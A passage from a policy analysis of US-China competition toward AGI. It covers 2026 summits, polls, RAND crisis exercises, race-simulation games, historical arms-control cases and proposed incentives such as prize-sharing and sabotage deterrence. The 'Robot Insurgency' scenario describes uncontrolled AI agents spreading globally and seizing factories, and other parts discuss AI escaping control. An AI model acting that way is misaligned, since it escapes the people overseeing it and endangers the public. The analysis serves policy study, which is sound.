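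The announcement did not define an incident. The term could cover a stolen model, a hacking attack or a market crash, as an investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Nobody had said who would answer the hotline, either. Triolo thinks each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and give the job to technical staff. In a speech on 10 November about the next round of talks, Bessent did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

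Bessent's agenda for that round went beyond a hotline. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough.

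The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision AI makes and did not want AI to carry out major military actions on its own. This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But none of the written statements from the meeting include the new pledge, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The pledge also limits only how armed forces use AI. Seven weeks earlier, the US secretary of war had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

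Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". Two months earlier, he had called the danger a hoax. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. He told NBC that both countries were very concerned about the technology and wanted at least minimal safeguards. When the interviewer asked what these were, he admitted that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian account of the interview.

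### What changed, and what didn't

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments began to describe AI as a shared danger. They agreed to exchange information and warn each other of accidents. At home, the US government moved from dismantling rules to asking for early access to models. China already had a process for reviewing models before release, and on 14 September it published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which supports sharing information about risks with other countries. Chinese officials have also discussed with companies whether to restrict foreign access to the companies' most advanced models, according to *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, an opinion article in The Indian Express by technology policy researcher Bharath Reddy.

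None of this limits how fast either country may develop AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls, which were meant to slow only China. Bessent said the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", and he was right, because a country could keep every promise it made in 2026 without falling behind in the race.

The companies went further than the governments, at least in what they announced. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as a precaution, and that Altman scaled back OpenAI's development too, saying that competition between American companies was no excuse for recklessness. Yet American companies had released much stronger models by late November, so development clearly hadn't stopped, though it might have been faster without the slowdown.

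### Why both governments refuse to slow down

American officials mostly say that China would overtake them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Sacks thought China "very unlikely" to join any global agreement on AI rules, according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*.

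Bessent instead uses the danger of AI as a reason to go faster. He said that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, made a similar argument four days after Amodei's essay, saying that "you cannot do safety from second place." This argument makes sense for hacking, because a better model can find software flaws and help repair them before an attacker uses them. It doesn't work for loss of control, because if the danger comes from the most advanced system, building that system sooner brings the danger closer.

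Sacks told the companies to slow down if they were frightened, and to "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission. He has a point, since no law requires a company to build the next model. But Altman and Amodei were asking governments for help because a company that slows down gives its competitors an opening, at home as well as in China, and Sacks's reply doesn't address that problem.

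Chinese officials see a slowdown as an American attempt to stay in front, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News. Amodei gave them good reason to think so when he called in his essay for the United States and its partners to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they would have room to slow down. A Chinese official would read this as a proposal to keep China permanently behind. China's diplomats also argue that American companies are responsible for the most dangerous advances, while China concentrates on using AI in its economy. Evidence that Chinese companies have copied American models weakens this argument, because it suggests that China wants similar capabilities.

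Chinese objections to slowing down fit Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the laggard must be more frightened than the frontrunner before it will pause. But Chan thinks China has become more willing to discuss an agreement as it has fallen behind. China could both resist a slowdown and want talks if its leaders hope that talks will restrain the Americans, or at least discourage further chip controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that stopping those controls was a major reason for Xi's unusual warmth towards Trump in Shenzhen. So China's interest in talks is weak evidence that it would accept limits on itself.

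### Public opinion

Americans have worried about AI for several years. Roussel and colleagues cite the first three of these polls, and MundoNow's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026) reports the last:

| Year | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction |
| 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | 61% believed that AI poses risks to humanity |
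| 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 64% wanted no superintelligence until its makers can show that it is safe and controllable |
| 2026 | NBC News | 70% were more concerned than excited about AI |

The polls show that a slower pace has had wide support for some time. About 60% also backed the six-month pause that the 2023 letter proposed. The percentages rise from row to row, but this doesn't show that concern increased, because each pollster asked a different question. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its figure deserves caution, though it is close to the others.

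Public concern would put more pressure on leaders if voters were mainly afraid of losing control of AI. Many worry about more immediate problems, such as their jobs, their children's education, and the noise and pollution of data centres near their homes. A government could address all of these without slowing the development of AGI. Trump, for example, advised towns with data centres to make the owners pay the community instead of shutting them out.

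### Why belief may not become policy

A country's AI policy is made by people who disagree with one another. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model, which treats each country as a single player. Disagreement affected the June order, which a few critics were able to delay overnight. Before the September summit, Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all. His cabinet was also split over selling chips to China, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured, while Bessent was more hawkish. Any arguments in Beijing are less visible.

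Elections could have pushed the government towards caution. Barack Obama urged Democrats to make AI regulation central to their campaigns, and Democrats in Congress asked Johnson to delay the September recess to pass safeguards, but Congress went into recess anyway. Republicans lost ground in the November midterms, and later that month Trump announced the joint guardrails with Xi. He had other reasons to change his tone, including a series of technology outages that led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, has called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. But Trump will be president for two more years. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that Congress can complicate his policies, but that White House decisions will remain influential. She does not expect the elections to change China's view of the United States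 much.

Money is another obstacle. Reddy says that frontier AI is expensive to build, and that companies need users and high valuations to pay for it, especially if they are about to sell shares to the public. *'A sick conspiracy'* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that share prices fell on the morning of 14 September when investors heard that AI might slow down. Trump counts such losses as a cost to the country. After Shenzhen, he told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). Such financial gains are the interim returns in Abraham and colleagues' model, which can outweigh the danger if AGI is far away.

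Company leaders can also have selfish reasons for wanting a slowdown. Sacks argued that they were partly afraid of being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump wondered why anyone would ask for rules that could bankrupt their own industry. Perhaps they believe what they say. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's stock-market listing is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because it postpones a way to raise money, though companies can delay listings for many reasons.

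Finally, senior American officials doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement with China. That doubt gives even a frightened government a reason to prefer steps it can take alone, such as testing its own companies' models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allow. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

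### Do leaders see too little danger, too large a prize, or an untrustworthy rival?

Leaders' fear could rise a long way without changing their government's choice. In an earlier example, racing was worth 16 points to each of two evenly matched countries. If their leaders' estimate of the expected cost of catastrophe tripled from 5 to 15, they would still race whatever the other side did. At 20, they would hold back only if they were more than 80% sure that the rival would too. Growing alarm without a slowdown is therefore consistent with Roussel and colleagues' model. For the same reason, we can't infer from rising concern that a moratorium is near unless we know how close leaders are to the threshold at which their choice could change.

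Low perceived danger explained Trump's position well in September, when he publicly called the danger a hoax. It explains his position less well now that he says he is very concerned, and it never explained Xi's. Wang says that the US government does consider AI risky but worries more about technological competition. The measures that both governments have accepted require little sacrifice, which suggests that they take the danger seriously enough to discuss it but not to give up much to avoid it.

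The large prize Washington sees in winning the race seems to be the best explanation for its position. If distrust of China were the only obstacle to an agreement, American officials would have a reason to describe terms they could accept, or to offer a pause that both sides could verify. Instead, Bessent says that the United States "must stay ahead", and Kratsios rejects global governance of AI in principle, which would rule out even an agreement that inspectors could enforce. On 20 November, Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference where he announced joint guardrails.

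But public statements are an imperfect guide to what a leader would do. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, even a leader who would willingly match a rival's restraint may sound hawkish. Trump was also speaking to voters and investors. His slogans are consistent with a president who would race against a restrained China, but they don't prove that he would.

Beijing's position looks more like distrust combined with reluctance to stay behind. Its leaders describe the danger more consistently than Trump does, but they suspect that a slowdown would serve American interests. They may also fear a different danger, since the spy chief's article was about a threat to the Party's rule. If Beijing worries most about AI inside China, it can reduce the danger by controlling its own companies, without Washington's help. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank,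 doubts for a similar reason that Chinese fear will lead to a negotiated solution, particularly while China feels that it is at a disadvantage.

Such fear could still make China more careful. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment uses the term "AI safety in parallel" for an approach in which each country reduces the risks from its own AI for its own security, regardless of what the other does. The domestic rules of 2026 are closer to this approach than to a mutual slowdown.

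The incident channel may provide better evidence about trust than any speech has. A government that reported an accident at one of its own laboratories would embarrass a leading company and might reveal something about its most advanced AI. If Washington or Beijing did so promptly, the other would learn that its rival was willing to give something up for safety. But if one side hid an accident and it came to light, the two could end up trusting each other less than before.

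## What do crisis exercises, surveys and past arms races show?

Speeches are a poor guide to what a leader would do once AGI seemed close, so researchers have looked for other evidence. Some put officials and analysts into a mock crisis and record what they recommend. Others run long games in which teams compete to build AGI, or test how a message changes survey answers. There are also a few historical cases in which governments made comparable choices about other technologies.

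### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

In a typical two-hour session, 10 to 16 people play the president's most senior national security advisers. A facilitator presents a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and asks what the president should do. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the players advise again. RAND has reported on at least 53 sessions in nine scenarios, in a series of publications that share the main title *Infinite Potential*. One draws lessons about loss of control from 26 of the sessions. Another, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), describes 10 more, in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic that began when an AI-generated virus escaped by accident.

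The scenario closest to the question of racing is "Two Moonshots", which RAND ran six times. Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed what it considered the AGI threshold and asked Washington for help.

Players' recommendations depended on which danger they took more seriously. Those who thought falling behind China was worse than any threat to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American development. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an entente with China. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Many also suggested more investment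 and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give AI companies access to classified data.

The formal models predict this pattern, but the exercise can't show that the beliefs caused the recommendations, because players weren't assigned their views at random. Distrust of China may lead a player both to dismiss loss of control and to favour racing, in which case better evidence about the danger wouldn't change that player's recommendation. Six sessions are also too few to tell which side would win the argument in a real cabinet.

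The scenario also begins with China already racing, so it provides little evidence of how the players would treat a China that held back. That response is what separates a coordination game from a prisoner's dilemma. Still, some players wanted an agreement with a country that had just launched a crash programme, so they evidently thought a race already under way could be stopped.

### Who gets the blame?

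In "Robot Insurgency", a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and robots across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and begun to seize factories.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that players' attitudes to China depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the AI spread. They recognised that they couldn't mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same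 time, so they asked for better ways to trace an attack.

Hostility to China was therefore not fixed, even among people who work on national security. But the cooperation they had in mind was an emergency response to an AI that had already escaped. By then neither country could gain by racing, so the players gave up no lead by cooperating. A government that would join such an effort might still refuse to slow down before an AI escaped.

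The players had less experience than their job titles in the exercise suggest. Of the 50 players in the four sessions, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Only the last session included only officials. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between sessions, which makes the sessions harder to compare.

### When China seems to pull ahead

In a third scenario, "Cyber Surprise", players faced a rival with a sudden lead. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions from 2025. In the scenario, China has built an AI called LING MAO that finds and repairs software flaws, and American spies start to lose their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, as well as Taiwan. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive.

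Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to use what access they still had before it disappeared. Some suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it" because they feared a lasting shift in power. They argued for taking these risks while admitting they had no reliable intelligence on what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had come.

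Expectations of a large prize thus made players more aggressive even though they knew very little about it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that this kind of ignorance is the main danger. She thinks states may miscalculate during a long period in which nobody knows what the other side has, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is itself the problem, because it makes companies and countries cut corners. The exercise supports Kreps's account of the danger better than her case for a faster race, because the players wanted information and a faster race would have given them even less time to collect it.

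The players' responses also depended on the scenario. They showed interest in working with China when faced with a rogue AI, but planned sabotage when faced with a Chinese breakthrough. In the "Societal Warfare" games in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, China exploits Americans' worries about AI safety and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Officials who had rehearsed that scenario might be quicker to suspect foreign involvement in a real safety campaign, although the players concluded that such propaganda works only where people already distrust the government and AI companies.

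RAND designed the exercises to find gaps in American planning, and they seem good at that. Girven, who helped write one of the reports, fairly describes the sessions as a growing body of evidence on how people reason about AGI. The sessions are much weaker evidence of what a president would decide, because a real president would have weeks of briefings, political rivals and something to lose.

### Games in which players build AGI

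Unlike RAND's players, who react to events, players in the game *Intelligence Rising* cause them. Usually, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policies and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep either decision secret. If a team builds AGI or something similar, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

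No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety problem, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Yet many players already knew about AI safety concerns, and those who played companies often stressed the importance of safety to others. Teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one with a large research programme cheated.

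The team in second place often behaved dangerously too. In quite a few games it attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, usually by hacking. In about a third of the more recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly over chips. Secret hacking capabilities seemed to destabilise games more than armies did, perhaps because everyone could see an army growing.

Chance is unlikely to explain why no team waited. If 40 teams had faced the choice independently and none had delayed, the true rate of delay would probably be below about 7%. The harder question is whether the players' choice resembles a leader's. Players who gamble and lose suffer no real consequences. The last-round problem applies here too. The session is about to end, so a team that waits gives up its chance to win and gets nothing in return, whereas a real government could expect to be around next year.

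Some of the results also reflect the game's rules. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected, and set up the game so that companies would get ahead of governments unless governments acted early. Facilitators also decide the consequences of many of the players' moves. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, where the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That outcome reflected his view of how Beijing would react, which may or may not be accurate.

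Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied mostly on memory for the others. The same three people helped to design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, as they acknowledge.

More encouragingly, games often ended better when players paused AI development before anyone reached AGI, though the facilitators suspect that such pauses were less realistic. Players may have found it easier to stop early than when AGI was close. The facilitators also came to believe that a good ending usually required each side to guarantee the other's independence, whoever won. The runner-up attacked because it expected to be dominated. In Abraham and colleagues' model, such a guarantee would raise the value of second place and so reduce the gain from racing, if the loser believed it.

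Players who represented the Chinese government took alignment at least as seriously as those who represented the American one, and both were more careful than those who represented the companies. This is evidence of how Westerners imagine the Chinese government would act, since 21 of the 43 games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, while eight were entirely online. Players felt less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

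RAND has begun to study directly what might tempt the country that is behind to attack the leader. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival, and how its beliefs about when AGI will arrive affect the risks it will take. RAND describes its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. In an earlier game, described in RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), players lead countries that are developing AGI and absorbing it into their societies.

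Researchers could get more data by replacing the human players with AI. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. Researchers can repeat such a game far more often than they can assemble former cabinet members. But the paper's answer to its title question, given in the subtitle, is "We Don't Know", and even a full explanation of why an AI player escalates would not show whether a president would do the same.

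### Does a warning change people's minds?

The exercises include some of the people whose decisions matter, but they have no control group. Survey experiments are weaker on who takes part, but researchers randomly assign what each participant reads, so they can tell whether a message changed people's answers.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early survey experiment with 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published it the following year in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Everyone read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. One group read nothing more, while the others also read a nationalist message, a warning about the risks of an arms race, or an appeal to common humanity. All of them then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work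 hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people mildly supported both military investment and cooperation. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so most of them didn't see the two as alternatives. The only clear effect came from the warning, which reduced support for military investment. Appeals to nationalism and to common humanity had little effect.

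So information about danger can weaken support for racing, at least in the first few minutes after people read it. The experiment also makes the American policy of November 2026 seem less strange, because a president who announces joint guardrails with China and repeats that "whoever wins SI wins" offers voters both things that Zhang and Dafoe's respondents wanted.

The survey is weaker evidence about AGI. It predates ChatGPT by four years and asked about military AI in general, not about a system that might escape control. Respondents faced no consequences for their answers and read only one paragraph of warning, whereas a president hears warnings from advisers who disagree. Everyone read that a race was starting, so the answers can't show what Americans would want if China held back. Researchers could test this better by telling some people that inspectors had confirmed a Chinese pause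 and others that China was racing, while varying the danger separately. Running the same test with Chinese respondents and with officials from both countries would show whether the two sides have the same threshold for restraint.

### Three choices that governments actually made

Leaders in the three historical cases faced real stakes, unlike participants in games and surveys. But each decision happened once and had many causes, so the cases can show that an outcome is possible without showing how likely it is.

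| Case | Perceived prize | Perceived danger | Trust | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb, from late 1944 | Victory over Japan and influence over the Soviet Union | Low for the US itself | Germany was no longer a competitor, but Washington distrusted Moscow | The US finished the bomb and used it |
| Biological weapons, from 1969 | Small for the US, larger for the Soviet Union | Other countries might copy a cheap weapon | Little, and no inspections | The US stopped, while the Soviet Union expanded in secret |
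| Nuclear arms control, from 1962 | Parity for the Soviet Union, continued superiority for the US | Nuclear war, which had just come close | Low, but each side could detect some violations | A hotline and a partial test ban in 1963, then limits on missiles in 1972 |

### The bomb after Germany dropped out

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the American project. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found German physicists' papers showing that Germany was far from building one, but the project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined out of fear of Hitler, left Los Alamos the next month. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

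A race may not end when the rival stops. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after its original reason for hurrying, the fear of a German bomb, had gone. By then the government had a project that would cost about $2 billion, a war with Japan and a growing rivalry with the Soviet Union. American AI companies have also spent enormous sums, and proof that China had no AGI programme might not persuade them or Washington to stop.

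The case doesn't show that leaders would race towards a danger they believed in, because the scientists had concluded that the test would almost certainly not ignite the atmosphere, and nobody expected a bomb to act on its own. Every model described earlier predicts racing when the prize is valuable and the winner faces little danger. Some scientists did stress the danger of an arms race after the war. Niels Bohr took that warning to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944, and a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck repeated it in June 1945. Neither changed the policy, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Leaders thus gave little weight to a danger that was a few years away and depended on someone else's response, which is how many of today's leaders see loss of control.

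### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His government thought that the weapons were unreliable and added little to its nuclear arsenal, and that American research might help poorer countries acquire a cheap means of mass killing. So it judged that the United States was better off without them whatever the Soviet Union did. Tegmark hopes for the same kind of self-interested restraint with AGI, and this case shows that a great power can abandon a whole class of weapons when it thinks they offer little benefit.

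The American renunciation of biological weapons did not bring Soviet restraint. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a lie. If he is right, a real act of restraint failed to build trust because the other side had no way to check it.

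Even a fatal accident didn't end the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and shifted production to Kazakhstan. American officials suspected the truth, but Russia did not acknowledge the programme until 1992. This fits Tan's prediction that a limited disaster won't slow a race. It also suggests that agreements enforced by the threat of retaliation can fail, because a country that cheats may be able to deny it for years.

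The United States could tolerate a rival cheating and getting ahead in biological weapons because its own nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Whether a country could tolerate second place in AGI depends on what the winner would gain, which is disputed. If Fearon is right that AGI won't overcome nuclear deterrence, a country that held back would keep much the same protection, but it would lose that protection if AGI could disarm a nuclear power.

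### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Within a year the two governments set up a hotline and, with Britain, signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Shared fear had led enemies to agree, which is the best historical support for the idea that rising fear could change the race to AGI.

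But the agreement required little sacrifice from either side, since both could keep testing underground, and did. The treaty left out underground tests largely because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Atmospheric tests didn't need inspections, because each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. The hotline and the incident channel of 2026 also require little sacrifice, since neither makes a country build anything more slowly.

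The fright of the Cuban missile crisis did not stop the arms race either. The Soviet Union had backed down from a position of weakness and resolved not to do so again. It went from a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 to about 1,500 ten years later. The two countries agreed to limit missile launchers and missile defences only once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up and satellites could count missile silos.

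Both governments learned from the Cuban missile crisis that nuclear war was a real danger, but the Soviet Union also learned that it was dangerous to be behind. A near-disaster with AI could affect Washington and Beijing in the same way, though it would probably be harder to interpret. Leaders in 1962 knew what a nuclear weapon would do because atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities, while leaders today still disagree about whether an AI could escape control at all. And if China insisted on catching up before it accepted any limits, as the Soviet Union did, the two countries might not have ten years to wait for an agreement.

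## Which measures would make restraint pay?

A frightening accident might push both governments towards restraint, or it might convince the one that was behind to catch up before holding back. Governments could also deliberately change the incentives by reducing the payoff for being first, making racing cost more, giving each side better grounds for trusting the other, or making sure both see the same danger.

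### Sharing the prize

In Abraham and colleagues' example, the winner gets 100 points and the loser 20, and racing raises a country's expected score by 16 before counting the risk of catastrophe. If the countries agree beforehand that the winner will give the loser 20 points, first place is worth 80 and second place 40. The gap between them halves, so the gain from racing falls to 8. Racing also brings an expected loss of 10 from catastrophe, so against a restrained rival it yields 66 points without the deal and 58 with it. Holding back yields 60 either way, so the deal turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

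For restraint to pay, each country would still have to think its rival at least 80% likely to hold back. If the winner handed over 27.5 points, 50% would be enough.

Two evenly matched countries lose nothing on average from the deal, because each is as likely to receive the 20 points as to give them up. But a country with an 88% chance of winning would expect to lose about 15 points by signing. The United States is ahead, so it has less reason to offer such a deal than China has to want one.

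Tan reaches a more demanding result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the paper in which the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision to deploy first. He proposes a "windfall clause", a treaty that gives the country in second place a share of the winner's gains. With π as the chance of alignment, D as each country's loss in a catastrophe and I as the cost of the investment, the share has to be at least

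(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

If π is 50% and I is 1, the required share is 45.5% when D is 10, 49.5% when D is 100 and 49.95% when D is 1,000. At that share, a country deploys AGI only when doing so would benefit the two countries taken together. Tan warns against fixing the share permanently, because it should rise with the danger. He would rather set it too high than too low, since the world can recover from a delay.

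Even an equal split of the prize would not restrain a government that trusted its own AGI more than its rival's. In the earlier example, that trust made going first worth an extra 10 points, ten times the cost of the investment, no matter how the two governments divided the prize.

### Would the winner pay?

Both results assume that the winner pays what it promised. If the two countries in Abraham and colleagues' example believe the winner will pay with probability r, the gain from racing is 16 − 8r. With a danger of 10, restraint is stable only if r is above 75%.

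Nobody could force a state with a decisive strategic advantage to pay a rival what it had promised. It might pay anyway, out of generosity or because its voters insisted, but a rival that relied on this would be risking its independence. Such a promise would do the most good when the prize is largest, but that is also when it is hardest to believe.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller says that promised rewards work best when the benefits are continuous, depend on good behaviour and leave each side little to gain by backing out. This favours sharing chips, model access or joint research before AGI arrives, so that neither country has to rely on the winner to be generous afterwards. Mueller suggests technology exchange between American and Chinese companies. He adds that even a project limited to America's allies might reassure Beijing, if Beijing expected those allies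 to restrain Washington. But sharing technology makes the rival more capable, which American chip controls are meant to prevent.

### Making an unsafe launch expensive

Tan also proposes a penalty that falls only on the winner. Before deploying AGI, a country or company would deposit a large sum with an independent custodian, and it would forfeit the money if it deployed without a safety certificate. The penalty must apply before any disaster, because nobody would be left to collect it after an extinction. The deposit affects a country's comparison of leading with following because only the leader can lose it, whereas a catastrophe would harm the country in either case.

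In Tan's earlier example, where π is 50%, I is 1 and D is 100, a country deploys once the prize exceeds 2. By his formula, a deposit of 20 raises that threshold to 22. A deposit of 200 raises it to 202, the point at which deployment benefits the two countries combined. His "double liability rule" therefore sets the deposit at twice one country's loss.

However, the formula assumes that the country loses its deposit only if the AGI is unaligned, which has a 50% chance here. Under the scheme as Tan describes it, the country loses its deposit for any uncertified launch. A certain loss deters more, so a deposit of 100 would be enough.

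Tan accepts that neither sum is possible if the catastrophe is global ruin. He thinks the rule could guide regulators on disasters that people would survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and a smaller deposit would still deter some launches. The rule suits companies better than governments, because companies answer to courts. No custodian could keep money out of reach of a state that had just become dominant, and Tan concedes that a leader might think dominance well worth losing the deposit.

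### Threatening to sabotage a racer

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can deter a dash for superintelligence, without relying on a court, by being ready to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival could disrupt a training run with a covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. It would have reason to do so because the state building the AI might either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone.

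Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the AI powers already live under the threat of it. To keep this deterrence stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

Sabotage lowers a racer's odds of winning. In Abraham and colleagues' example, racing alone raises a country's chance from 50% to 70%. If sabotage succeeds a quarter of the time, and cuts the country's chance to 30% when it does, racing gives the country a 60% chance on average. The gain from racing then falls from 16 to 8, as it did when the winner shared the prize.

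But suppose the saboteur has poor intelligence and also hits a restrained country a fifth of the time, with the same effect. Restraint now gives only a 46% chance of winning, so racing is worth 11.2. This exceeds the danger of 10, so the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of sabotage encourages restraint only if the saboteur can tell a racing country from a restrained one.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that any government could restrain a rival by threatening to attack its AI projects. AI advances in many small steps, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably prevent the attack, so each side would want to strike early. He also thinks threats of physical attack aren't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets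 in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase he quotes from an earlier article he wrote with two colleagues.

MAIM also differs from the Cold War arrangement it imitates. Mazarr points out that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first. Under MAIM, each side would always have to be ready to strike first.

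Mueller worries more about covert sabotage, which avoids the problem of hitting hundreds of targets. A state that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation, though an attack small enough to hide may also achieve less. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is behind, either. If each side destroyed the other's best data centres, the leader would lose more, which Mueller compares to giving up a rook to take a queen in chess.

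Miles Brundage, in the same collection, prefers penalties attached to published rules. He would make access to new chips depend on agreed safety standards, with switches that could disable the chips remotely after a confirmed breach. Tariffs and embargoes could add pressure, and he would threaten force only in extreme cases. Countries would know which acts would be penalized. But the switches would give power to whoever controls the chips, and American companies and their partners make most advanced chips. China would be agreeing to a restraint it could not impose in return, which would give it another reason to make its own chips.

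### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence on the other, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society harder to damage. He considers this resilience the most important element. It includes dispersing and hardening data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing essential services to operate through a disruption.

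He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". It depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment at which one country could disarm the other. He accepts that a single profound threshold would change his conclusion. In an intelligence explosion of the kind described earlier, a country could invest steadily and still fall far behind.

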